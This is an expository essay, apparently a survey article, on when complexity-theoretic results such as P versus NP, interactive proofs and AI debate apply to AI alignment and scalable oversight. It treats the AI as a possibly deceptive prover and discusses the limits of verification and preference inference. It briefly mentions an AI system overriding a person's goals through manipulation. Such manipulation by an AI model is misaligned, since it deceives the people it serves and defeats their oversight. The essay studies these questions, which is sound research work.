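# When complexity-theoretic arguments do and do not apply to alignment questions

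## What complexity theory measures and why alignment researchers use it

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication a computer needs to solve a problem. Its results sort problems into those that stay manageable as their inputs grow, those that probably do not, and those that no computer can solve at all. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, have used these results since the late 2010s. Some use them to argue that people can supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves, and others to argue that nobody can ever be sure such a system is safe. Either argument works only if its theorem applies to the problem the alignment researcher actually has.

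### Problems, inputs and running time

A computational problem, in the technical sense, is an infinite family of inputs with a defined correct output for each. The standard example is satisfiability. An input is a formula built from variables that can be true or false, such as

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y) and (not x or not z) and (not y or not z)

and the correct output is "yes" if some choice of values makes the whole formula true, and "no" otherwise. Each bracket is a clause, and all the clauses have to hold at once. For this formula the answer is yes. The first clause requires at least one true variable and the other three forbid any two from being true together, so x true, y false, z false will do. Three of the eight possible assignments work. The problem called satisfiability covers every such formula of every length; the one above is a single instance.

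The size of an input, usually written n, is the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm's worst-case running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n. If that number stays below c·nᵏ for some constants c and k, whatever the value of n, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, which theorists treat as the rough boundary of "efficient". They count steps on a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer from 1936, so that the count doesn't depend on any particular computer. Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* uses the same model to state the P versus NP question formally.

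The obvious way to solve satisfiability is to try every assignment, but this does not run in polynomial time. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. On the same machine, an algorithm that takes n³ steps would process an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second.

### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that computers can solve, or whose solutions they can check, within some limit on resources. The following are the classes that come up in arguments about alignment, along with the problems outside all of them.

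| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | Does this assignment satisfy this formula? |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and no "no" has one | Is this formula satisfiable? (The witness is an assignment.) |
| co-NP | The mirror image of NP: every "no" has a short checkable witness, and no "yes" has one | Is this formula false under every assignment? |
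| #P | Counting problems: how many witnesses does an input to an NP problem have? | How many assignments satisfy this formula? |
| PSPACE | Problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Who wins this board game, with a cap on the number of turns, under perfect play? |
| EXP | Problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | Does this program stop within N steps, where N is a number written in ordinary digits? |
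| NEXP | Like NP, but the witness and the time to check it may be exponentially long | Is this enormous formula satisfiable, given only a small circuit that produces any clause on request? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm answers correctly on every input, at any cost | Does this program ever stop? |

A problem is hard for a class (NP-hard, PSPACE-hard) if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is the problem of finding a group of a given size in a given social network whose members are all friends with one another. Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 such Facebook users in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and says tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to it. A fast algorithm for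 any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

P is contained in both NP and co-NP, both of those in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXP, and EXP in NEXP. Few of these classes are known to be strictly larger than the one before. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP and that NP differs from NEXP, because a machine with exponentially more time can solve strictly more problems. Turing proved that undecidable problems exist. Almost everything else that people quote is conjecture, including the claims that P differs from NP, that NP differs from co-NP, and that either of them differs from PSPACE. Fortnow describes the gap between PSPACE and NEXP as something "we believe" in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and he notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute the counting functions in #P. Since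 P and EXP differ, either PSPACE is strictly larger than P or EXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, or both, but nobody has shown which.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. The week before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic version of the question that concerns polynomials instead of true/false formulas, but this does not settle P versus NP. Fortnow expects not to see a proof in his lifetime, while Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Widely used conjectures can also fail. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) discusses an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how long solving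 satisfiability must take.

### Provers, verifiers and oracles

The definition of NP involves two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover can use any method and any amount of computation to find a witness, which it sends to the verifier in a single message. The verifier does not trust the prover, so it checks the witness itself, but it has only polynomial time to do so.

In an interactive proof, the prover and verifier can exchange many messages, and the verifier can toss coins. Interactive proofs, introduced in the 1980s, must meet two requirements. If the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with high probability. If the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy or computing power, can get the verifier to accept with more than a small probability.

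Suppose a prover claims that two large networks differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier cannot work this out alone, but it can secretly pick one of the networks by coin toss, rename its points at random, and ask the prover which network the renamed copy came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the copy then gives no information about which one was picked. If they repeat the test twenty times, a prover whose claim is false has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right every time. The verifier can therefore be confident of a fact it could not have computed, even though the prover was free to lie.

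With enough rounds, interactive proofs can verify exactly the problems in PSPACE, and with several provers that cannot communicate with each other, they can verify those in NEXP. *Open No More* recounts both results, and Fortnow proved the second with László Babai and Carsten Lund. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applies the set-up directly to AI, with neural networks as prover and verifier.

An oracle is a black box that answers any query in one step. Theorists give algorithms access to oracles to study what the algorithms could do with help that nobody can analyse. In alignment research, the oracle usually stands for human judgement. A protocol can ask a person whether a paragraph is misleading or a plan is acceptable, but there is no source code for the answer that anyone could check.

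### Why a supervisor resembles a verifier

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people approve of. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight methods help a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system when people can no longer tell the difference. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes the aim as accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, describes it as rewarding the intended behaviour correctly even when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour.

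In the comparison with an interactive proof, the AI system is the powerful party, whose honesty nobody can take for granted. The weak party, who must decide whether to accept, is a person or a smaller model standing in for one. The comparison is attractive because the second requirement on interactive proofs holds against every possible prover, including one that is trying to deceive, so a guarantee of this form needs no theory of the AI system's goals. AISI hopes such analysis will provide conditions under which a training method has desirable equilibria (stable outcomes of the game that the models play), proofs that some methods cannot work, and bounds on the error of the rest.

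A real overseer does not match the textbook verifier exactly, and it has some powers that the verifier lacks. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* relies on the verifier's control over the AI model's execution, which lets it rewind the model to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else. But a real overseer usually starts with less information than a textbook verifier. In the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the verifier has a full description of the computation but is too weak to run it. The paper leaves open the case in which nobody can write that description, as happens whenever people train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do themselves.

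### Three families of argument

Most arguments that carry complexity theory over to alignment belong to one of three families.

The first family starts from the gap between checking a solution and producing one. Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, states the P versus NP question as whether every problem with efficiently verifiable solutions also has efficiently computable ones. If the answer is no, as most theorists expect, then some work is easy to check but infeasible to do, and people can give such work to an AI system and keep only what passes inspection. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare tasks that a person can demonstrate to P, and tasks that a person can only judge to NP. Their example of the second kind is making a robot with an unfamiliar body do a backflip. Hardly anyone could operate the controls, but anyone can see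 whether the robot landed it. They add that a person may miss a subtle flaw in an answer, in which case judging alone is not enough.

Arguments in the second family concern the reach of an oversight method. In these arguments, a protocol lets a weak judge decide every problem in some very large class, and is therefore expected to keep working as AI systems become more capable. The best-known case is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. They illustrate the idea with Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. They hope that the quality of supervision need not limit how capable an aligned system can be, but they call the complexity results "analogies only",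 a caveat that later users of the argument do not always repeat.

The third family of arguments is the opposite, that verification is computationally hard or impossible, so nobody can assure alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results of this kind. One, a 2017 theorem by Katz and colleagues, is that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Another, a 2026 theorem by Agarwal, is that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures as general as a Turing machine. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably. The undecidability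 results rest on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for programs in general, any non-trivial question about what they compute. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* concedes that such results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

Optimistic and pessimistic arguments about alignment use the same mathematics. P ≠ NP is the reason to expect that checking a solution is easier than producing one, and also the reason to regard an NP-hard verification task as infeasible. The argument for debate uses PSPACE to describe how much a limited verifier can decide with help. On the pessimistic side, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* proves that checking the safety of a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard. These results are consistent, and a problem's complexity class alone doesn't support either side, because a verifier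 who can't solve a problem alone may be able to solve it by questioning a powerful prover.

### One question about one system has no complexity class

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows over an infinite family of inputs, so a single input has no complexity class. For example, if the question is whether one particular formula with a million variables is satisfiable, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will answer correctly and almost instantly. We may not know which program is right, but that doesn't affect its running time. Chess on the ordinary eight-by-eight board has no complexity class for the same reason, so theorists who classify chess first generalise it to boards of every size.

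"Is this model, with these weights, safe to deploy next month?" is a question about a single model. To apply a complexity theorem to it, a researcher has to choose a family of questions that contains it, such as all networks of a certain design paired with all properties expressible in a certain language, and define the correct answer for each member. If the family is hard, no efficient method answers every question in it, but the question about this model may still be easy. Much of the disagreement over complexity arguments in alignment is about which family to choose, and readers can't assess an argument that never names one.

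A reader who meets such an argument can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. Has anyone stated the task as a computational problem, with a correct output for every input?
2. For that problem, is checking an answer really easier than producing one?
3. Which problems can the proposed oversight method reach in theory, and is this one of them?
4. Does the proof system still work when part of the computation is human judgement?
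5. Can the honest side afford to play its part?
6. Do real judges and trained models satisfy the assumptions of the formal model?
7. If the theorem is that nobody can verify alignment, which systems, properties and methods of verification does it cover?
8. Does the conclusion depend on worst-case inputs, on very large inputs or on an unproved conjecture?

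## Checking whether the task has been stated as a computation

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreements about AI with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, to Christiano's belief, as Wentworth reads him, that solutions are generally easy to check. If so, people could delegate much of the work of alignment to AI systems. Some commenters disputed that reading of Christiano. Another asked whether advanced AI would need to solve any problems outside NP, and Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, giving choosing a fridge as his first example.

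### The fridge exchange

Wentworth wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. To show that this task is in NP, he would need to write a Boolean circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) that some input satisfies exactly when a given fridge is the best one for him, and he has no idea how. He adds that putting a quantum-level simulation of himself inside the circuit wouldn't help, because his long-term values match neither what he says he values nor what his choices reveal. A mathematical proof from an AI system that one fridge was best wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. He concludes that the problem is "decidedly not in NP".

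A commenter attributed the difficulty to two different meanings of the word "problem". Some computational problems almost certainly lie outside NP, such as #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. A program can still solve #SAT by trying every assignment and counting the ones that work, though it would be hopelessly slow on long formulas. For choosing a fridge, the commenter could not describe any process that would give the answer, however slow. If someone did write a polynomial-time function for scoring fridges, the problem would be in P, because the shopper could score every fridge on offer and take the highest.

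The commenter is right. Both sides agree that P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect that people can check a fridge recommendation. But "outside NP" suggests that the problem belongs to a harder complexity class, which leads people to look for a stronger proof system. Another commenter did this, pointing out that probabilistic proof checking reaches NEXP, so a very large class of problems is in some sense easy to verify. The fridge question isn't in NEXP or any other class, because nobody has defined its correct output, so even a proof that P = NP that came with a fast algorithm wouldn't help the shopper.

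Once somebody defines the output, the complexity class depends on how they specify the task, even if the shopper and her values stay the same. In the commenter's version, the input is a list of fridges, so one pass through the list is enough. If the input is instead a manufacturer's catalogue of 100 optional features and a scoring formula, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible fridges, and deciding whether any of them scores above a given threshold is, in general, NP-complete.

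### The unlimited-computation test

The comparison with #SAT suggests a test for any task. A task passes if someone could write a program that gives the right answer using only the inputs the task supplies, on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. #SAT passes this test, but the fridge task as Wentworth describes it does not.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the test with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued correctly that a man was hidden inside, but also that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal sequence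 of moves. The search is finite, because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could finish it, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon already knew what a chess-playing machine had to compute, which Poe did not, and lacked a fast way to compute it.

The article also warns about theories that only look like programs. Someone could write that an ideal chess program evaluates the "ideal goodness" of each move, give this quantity a Greek letter and develop pages of analysis. A programmer who tried to build it would finish the board display and the move input, but wouldn't know what code to write for the module that computes goodness. Calling on an oracle for the goodness of moves doesn't help if nobody can say what the oracle computes. Another way to hide the gap is to write a formula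 for the parts one understands and add a term for the rest, as in "Score each fridge on price, volume and noise, plus whatever else matters to the buyer."

A precisely stated task can still fail the test, as undecidable problems do. A task that fails as people now state it might also pass once someone states it differently. Poe had no method and wrongly concluded that there couldn't be one. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* calls the boundary between what people do and don't know how to do with unlimited computing power an "important frontier", and Shannon moved that boundary by describing a method for playing chess.

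### Limits of computation, information and specification

Unless it is undecidable, a task fails the test either because its inputs don't contain the facts that settle the answer or because no one has said what would make an answer correct. More computing power wouldn't fix either problem.

| Limited by | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Time or memory to run a procedure that someone can already write down | Better algorithms, more hardware, or a powerful prover who does the work and lets a weaker party check it |
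| Information | Facts that the inputs do not determine | Measurement, repeated experiments, better records |
| Specification | A rule that makes one answer correct | A decision about what the question means |

Complexity theorems concern the first row. Many real tasks belong in more than one row. Wentworth's other examples, which he also offers as problems outside NP, fall in different rows.

In one of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers build an expensive product that they can launch only once, and it works only if all 100 do their part correctly. Wentworth's part is the backup yellow connector widget. If the product fails, there is a definite answer to whether he did his job correctly, assuming the widget had a clear design, but the failure is only weak evidence either way. Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. The product then fails 63% of the time,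 and learning that it failed raises the chance that Wentworth made a mistake only from 1% to about 1.6%. Even unlimited computing power couldn't improve that estimate without more evidence. Someone would have to examine the wreckage, which Wentworth says would itself be a large and expensive project.

The biology paper is similar. It claims that FoxO, a family of proteins that switch genes on and off, mediates the inflammatory response during a kind of skull surgery. A program could search the paper for signs of selective analysis or clumsily invented data. But a careful fraud or an unlucky sample can produce the same text as a sound experiment, so no computation on the text alone can distinguish them. The task is also slightly underspecified, since Wentworth asks whether the result is "basically correct", but the main remedy is to repeat the experiment.

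Wentworth wants to know whether the outsourced C code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. The first question is hard to specify. He points out that expressing what he wants in a formal verification language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to express it. He also expects that security experts would distrust whatever assumptions the formal verifier made. But some parts of the problem are easy to state, such as the claim that no file of up to one kilobyte makes the program write outside its own memory within a billion steps on a given machine. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ such files, and an unlimited computer could check the claim by running the program on every one. Computation is the only limit on checking this claim, so complexity-theoretic arguments can apply to it.

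Properties of AI systems can be sorted in the same way. An unlimited computer could determine whether a model with fixed weights and random sampling switched off ever prints a certain password in response to a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, by trying every such prompt. Wentworth's candidates for dangerous properties that are hard to verify are further from being computations. One is whether the system builds another AI system. A programmer could check this by running the model, given a definition of "another AI system" and an exact simulation of the surroundings, but nobody has such a simulation for a real deployment. Another candidate is whether the system's notion of "human" extends to unfamiliar cases in the way ours does. If people haven't yet decided a case, there is nothing to compare the system's answer with.

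### Why behaviour does not determine preferences

One way to fill in the missing score for fridges is to infer it from what the buyer does. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it looks for the reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, that the person is trying to maximise. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so a method has to work out the mistakes and the reward together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

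In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a policy π lists what the person does in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π and the environment perfectly. In the fridge case, the observer knows what the buyer would choose in every shop, at every price and after every advertisement, so watching her longer would add nothing.

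Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function therefore fits the behaviour perfectly under some assumption about how the person plans. For example, a buyer who picks the quiet fridge may like quiet and choose well, like noise and always choose wrongly, or not care about noise and pick quiet fridges out of habit.

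An AI system that settles on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. A policy's regret is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the AI system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst achievable totals, and let −R be its negative. Any reward a policy gains under R it loses under −R, so its two regrets always add up to the whole gap, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the observer can't rule out either R or −R.

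When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this helps, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
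- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, which is close to the shortest possible, since any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. A sensible explanation also has an equally short opposite. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then plans as p would, because the two reversals cancel out. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its negation.

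The method also fails when it accounts for running time. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann replace program length with measures that also count the number of steps, and the explanation in which the person wants nothing still scores about as well as any other. So do the other two explanations, provided the planner can read the reward function's source code.

The weakest part of the paper is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being is much longer than these absurd ones. Part of their evidence is that biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. This suggests that a reasonable account is long, but not that a shorter account would produce the same behaviour. The reasonable account could even be the shortest, but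 it would be only a few lines shorter than the absurd ones, and its opposite would be about as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that methods of this kind cannot establish a reasonable reward function "no matter how powerful they become" without what they call normative assumptions, such as which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake. Designers have to add these assumptions because observation can't supply them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree when judging one another's wants and errors. The theorem therefore leaves open that a few well-chosen assumptions plus a lot of data could be enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later took several popular models of behaviour as its assumptions and characterised exactly the ambiguity that remains under each. It considers eliminating that ambiguity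 unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains.

Looking inside the person's head may not be enough to tell the observer which reward function the person has. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding of Bob's could beat. Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether her estimate of winning came from the cards or from Bob's manner. But that works only if the variable called "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests, and a brain has no named variables. Wentworth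 made the same point about the quantum-level simulation. In a forum discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not without a function from the model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases, and nobody has written one.

### Defining the answer by long reflection

One way around the difficulty is to define the right answer as whatever the person would conclude if they had all the relevant facts and could think for as long as they liked. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and particular judgements until the two are consistent, is a well-known idea of this sort.

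The definition removes the need to find Wentworth's values in his behaviour or his neurons. Given the quantum-level simulation, a programmer could let the simulated Wentworth think about fridges for a thousand years and then ask which one he wants. An unlimited computer could run this procedure, so the fridge question would pass the test. The remaining obstacles would be a lack of computing power and of facts about Wentworth's brain.

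But the programmer has to decide what state the simulated Wentworth starts in, what he reads and in which order, whom he argues with, and when he stops. These decisions wouldn't matter if every sensible choice led to the same fridge, but Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that they might matter. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices break the standard rules of rational choice, and found that people disagreed about which answer was rational. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. Other researchers found that people's assessments of their own values shift with the order of the questions. These findings are about ordinary judgement, and nobody knows whether a thousand years of thought would remove the differences or enlarge them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the existing philosophical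 proposals, including reflective equilibrium, "underdefined and disputed".

A good reflection procedure must also admit persuasive arguments and keep out manipulation, but the programmer can't tell the two apart without what the procedure was meant to supply. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that can alter a person's behaviour so that the behaviour perfectly serves some new goal. The person may be rational and now have the new goal, or may still have the old goal, which the AI system has overridden. Both explanations fit the altered behaviour, so even an observer who knows everything the person does, before and after, needs a normative assumption to choose between them.

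Reflection also cannot supply missing information, so the worker on the failed product could think indefinitely and still not know whether the widget was sound.

### Treating human judgement as an oracle

Theorists who work on debate usually take a different approach. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observe that the classical methods for checking a powerful prover apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions, while training an AI system to follow human intent relies mainly on feedback from human judgement. They treat human judgement as an oracle and ask what follows from its answers, without trying to define good judgement.

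In the simplest version, the oracle O answers every question with 0 or 1. A machine M, which stands for a set of written instructions, takes an input x and can consult O as it runs. The correct answer for x is whatever M outputs, written M^O(x). A problem belongs to NP relative to O if there is a polynomial-time machine M such that the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some short witness w gives M^O(x, w) = 1. The witness might be a plan that an AI system proposes, and M a long procedure for checking the plan with the help of many human judgements.

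In their worked example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The machine M is a plan in ordinary language: search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle. Suppose one AI system discards a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

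Every step here has a defined result, although nobody has defined "clear methodological flaw". The oracle can also supply facts, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it to represent search results and sensor readings as well as human opinion. The fridge question can take the same form. M could be instructions to ask the buyer how much she would pay for a quieter motor, an extra shelf or five more years of service, look up each fridge's figures, and add up the results. This problem is easy relative to the oracle, as the commenter predicted for any fridge score that can be computed in polynomial time.

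By the strict standard of *Unbounded analysis*, a solution cannot rely on an oracle that nobody can specify. The human-judgement oracle comes closer to meeting that standard than the oracle of ideal chess moves, because people exist and will answer questions, but this helps only with questions that people can answer well. If M consists of the single query "Is this the best fridge by your long-term values?", it satisfies every formal definition. But whatever the buyer replies then counts as the correct answer, so the computation M defines is not the task Wentworth described.

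Whether debate gives safe answers depends on the choice of M, which theorems about debate take as given. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving writes that the theoretical models assume a machine M, with access to a human oracle, that would give a safe answer if run in full but is impractical to run in full. Debate is a way to skip most of the steps. M already includes the decisions about when to consult a person, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges, so a theorem about skipping steps cannot show that those decisions were good. Models without a human oracle also take the computation as given. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves how few bits a judge needs to read to decide a debate, starting from a fixed function, known to both debaters and the judge, that assigns 0 or 1 to every input.

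An oracle is also more consistent than the human judges it represents. In the basic model, the same question always gets the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for an oracle that answers at random, with fixed probabilities and independently each time, which allows for raters who disagree. In both versions, what the judge saw a minute earlier can affect the answer only if the question includes it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, and limits of expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. The random oracle can represent a conflict of values only as a percentage. The model also requires M to output 1 with probability above two-thirds when the right answer is "yes", and below one-third when it is "no". If disagreement among the raters leaves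 that probability near 50% for some input, the model assigns that input no correct answer.

Judges can also be wrong in the same direction every time, and the model by itself provides no standard for identifying the error. In the comments under his post, Wentworth says he has often noticed his neck getting sore at a desk, and only then realised that the chair and screen were making him hold it at an awkward angle. Asked at the start whether the desk was comfortable, he would presumably have said yes. An M that asks again after a month would catch the problem, but only if its author had anticipated neck strain.

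Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim, roughly, that if extremely extensive human reflection could verify a solution, then a small, fixed amount of human judgement can verify it too, given two competing AI systems that can predict what people would say. The limitations they list include the need for these predictions to be accurate and the requirement that a person could, at least in principle, have checked the whole argument by reading it. For the theorem to apply, somebody also has to write the reflection down as a machine M, with definite questions at definite points. The caffeine researcher can do that in half a page. No one has written comparable instructions for deciding whether an AI system's ten-year plan for a country is a good one, so the theorem does not yet apply to that decision.

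## Checking whether verifying an answer is easier than producing it

Even for a precisely stated task, checking an answer may be no easier than producing one. The plan to have AI systems write alignment research, with people only checking it, depends on checking being much easier than writing.

### How much of the argument comes from P versus NP

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out this plan at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his five reasons for optimism is that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he supports with examples from five areas. Only one of these involves P versus NP. He writes that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which implies "a large class of problems for which this property is formally true". The other four come from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in,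 shoppers can compare phones they could never build, employers judge work in far less time than it takes to do, and academics review papers in a few hours.

In his academic example, Leike estimates that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to produce, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right about a paper's claims.

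Christiano relies even less on complexity theory. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he appeals to "pragmatic experience in R&D", where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he gave recognising a good computer science paper, judging software, confirming a theory in physics and finding out whether a graphics chip works. Some of these came with conditions. The software example, for instance, assumes that the buyer can use the program and receives a clear explanation of how it works, along with good tests. The original passage does not mention P versus NP, which other commenters brought up after he gave these examples.

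A fast algorithm proving that P = NP would remove one of Leike's five kinds of example and none of Christiano's, and a proof that P ≠ NP would leave both arguments about as strong as they are now. Both rest mainly on generalising from experience, which is mixed. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists sudoku and web search among the tasks that are easier to check than to do, but notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that it takes years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy but only seconds to propose it. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier relative to solving. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for code.

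### The halting-program objection

Wentworth objected in 2022 that people who think a lot about P versus NP draw too broad a lesson from it. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* quotes him as saying that the accurate lesson is that "among problems in NP, verification is easier than generation". NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this lesson applies only where checking is already easy. Even within NP, the claim is slightly too strong, because NP includes all of P, where finding a solution may take no more computation than checking one.

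His counterexample outside NP is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But verifying an answer is impossible in general, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that the example compares two different tasks. The author may pick any halting program, while the checker must handle every program anyone could submit. If the checker only has to handle the program the author wrote, the task is easy, because the author can choose one with no loops or recursive calls, which obviously halts.

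Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, argues that for any fixed problem, checking is never harder than generating, provided people may choose the proof system. P and NP classify yes-or-no problems, and a problem can have many proof systems, some much easier to use than others. If an algorithm A finds a proof in one system whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise, we can define a second system in which every proof is the empty string and the checker runs A on the input, accepting if A finds a proof. Checking in the second system takes no more computation than generating in the first. Kosoy calls this the trivial half of the claim that checking is easier than generating. The substantial half is that for some problems, checking is feasible in some proof system while generating is infeasible in all of them.

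Her argument refutes the counterexample, but it is little help to someone who wants to delegate. People delegate work because they can't do it themselves, and the checker in the second proof system has to redo all of it.

The argument also assumes that the author and the checker face the same question, but an author who builds an instance around a secret faces an easier one. For example, an author can multiply two 300-digit primes and announce that the product has exactly two prime factors. A checker who sees only the product has no known feasible way to confirm this on an ordinary computer. If the author also hands over the primes, the checker needs only one multiplication and two fast primality tests, so how hard work is to check depends partly on what its author hands over with it. Leike's own exceptions have the same structure. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but without the key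 it is hard to tell whether a file contains one. He also listed handwritten signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. When he used that example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify them but they are very hard to forge without the secret key.

### Sending back whatever nobody can check

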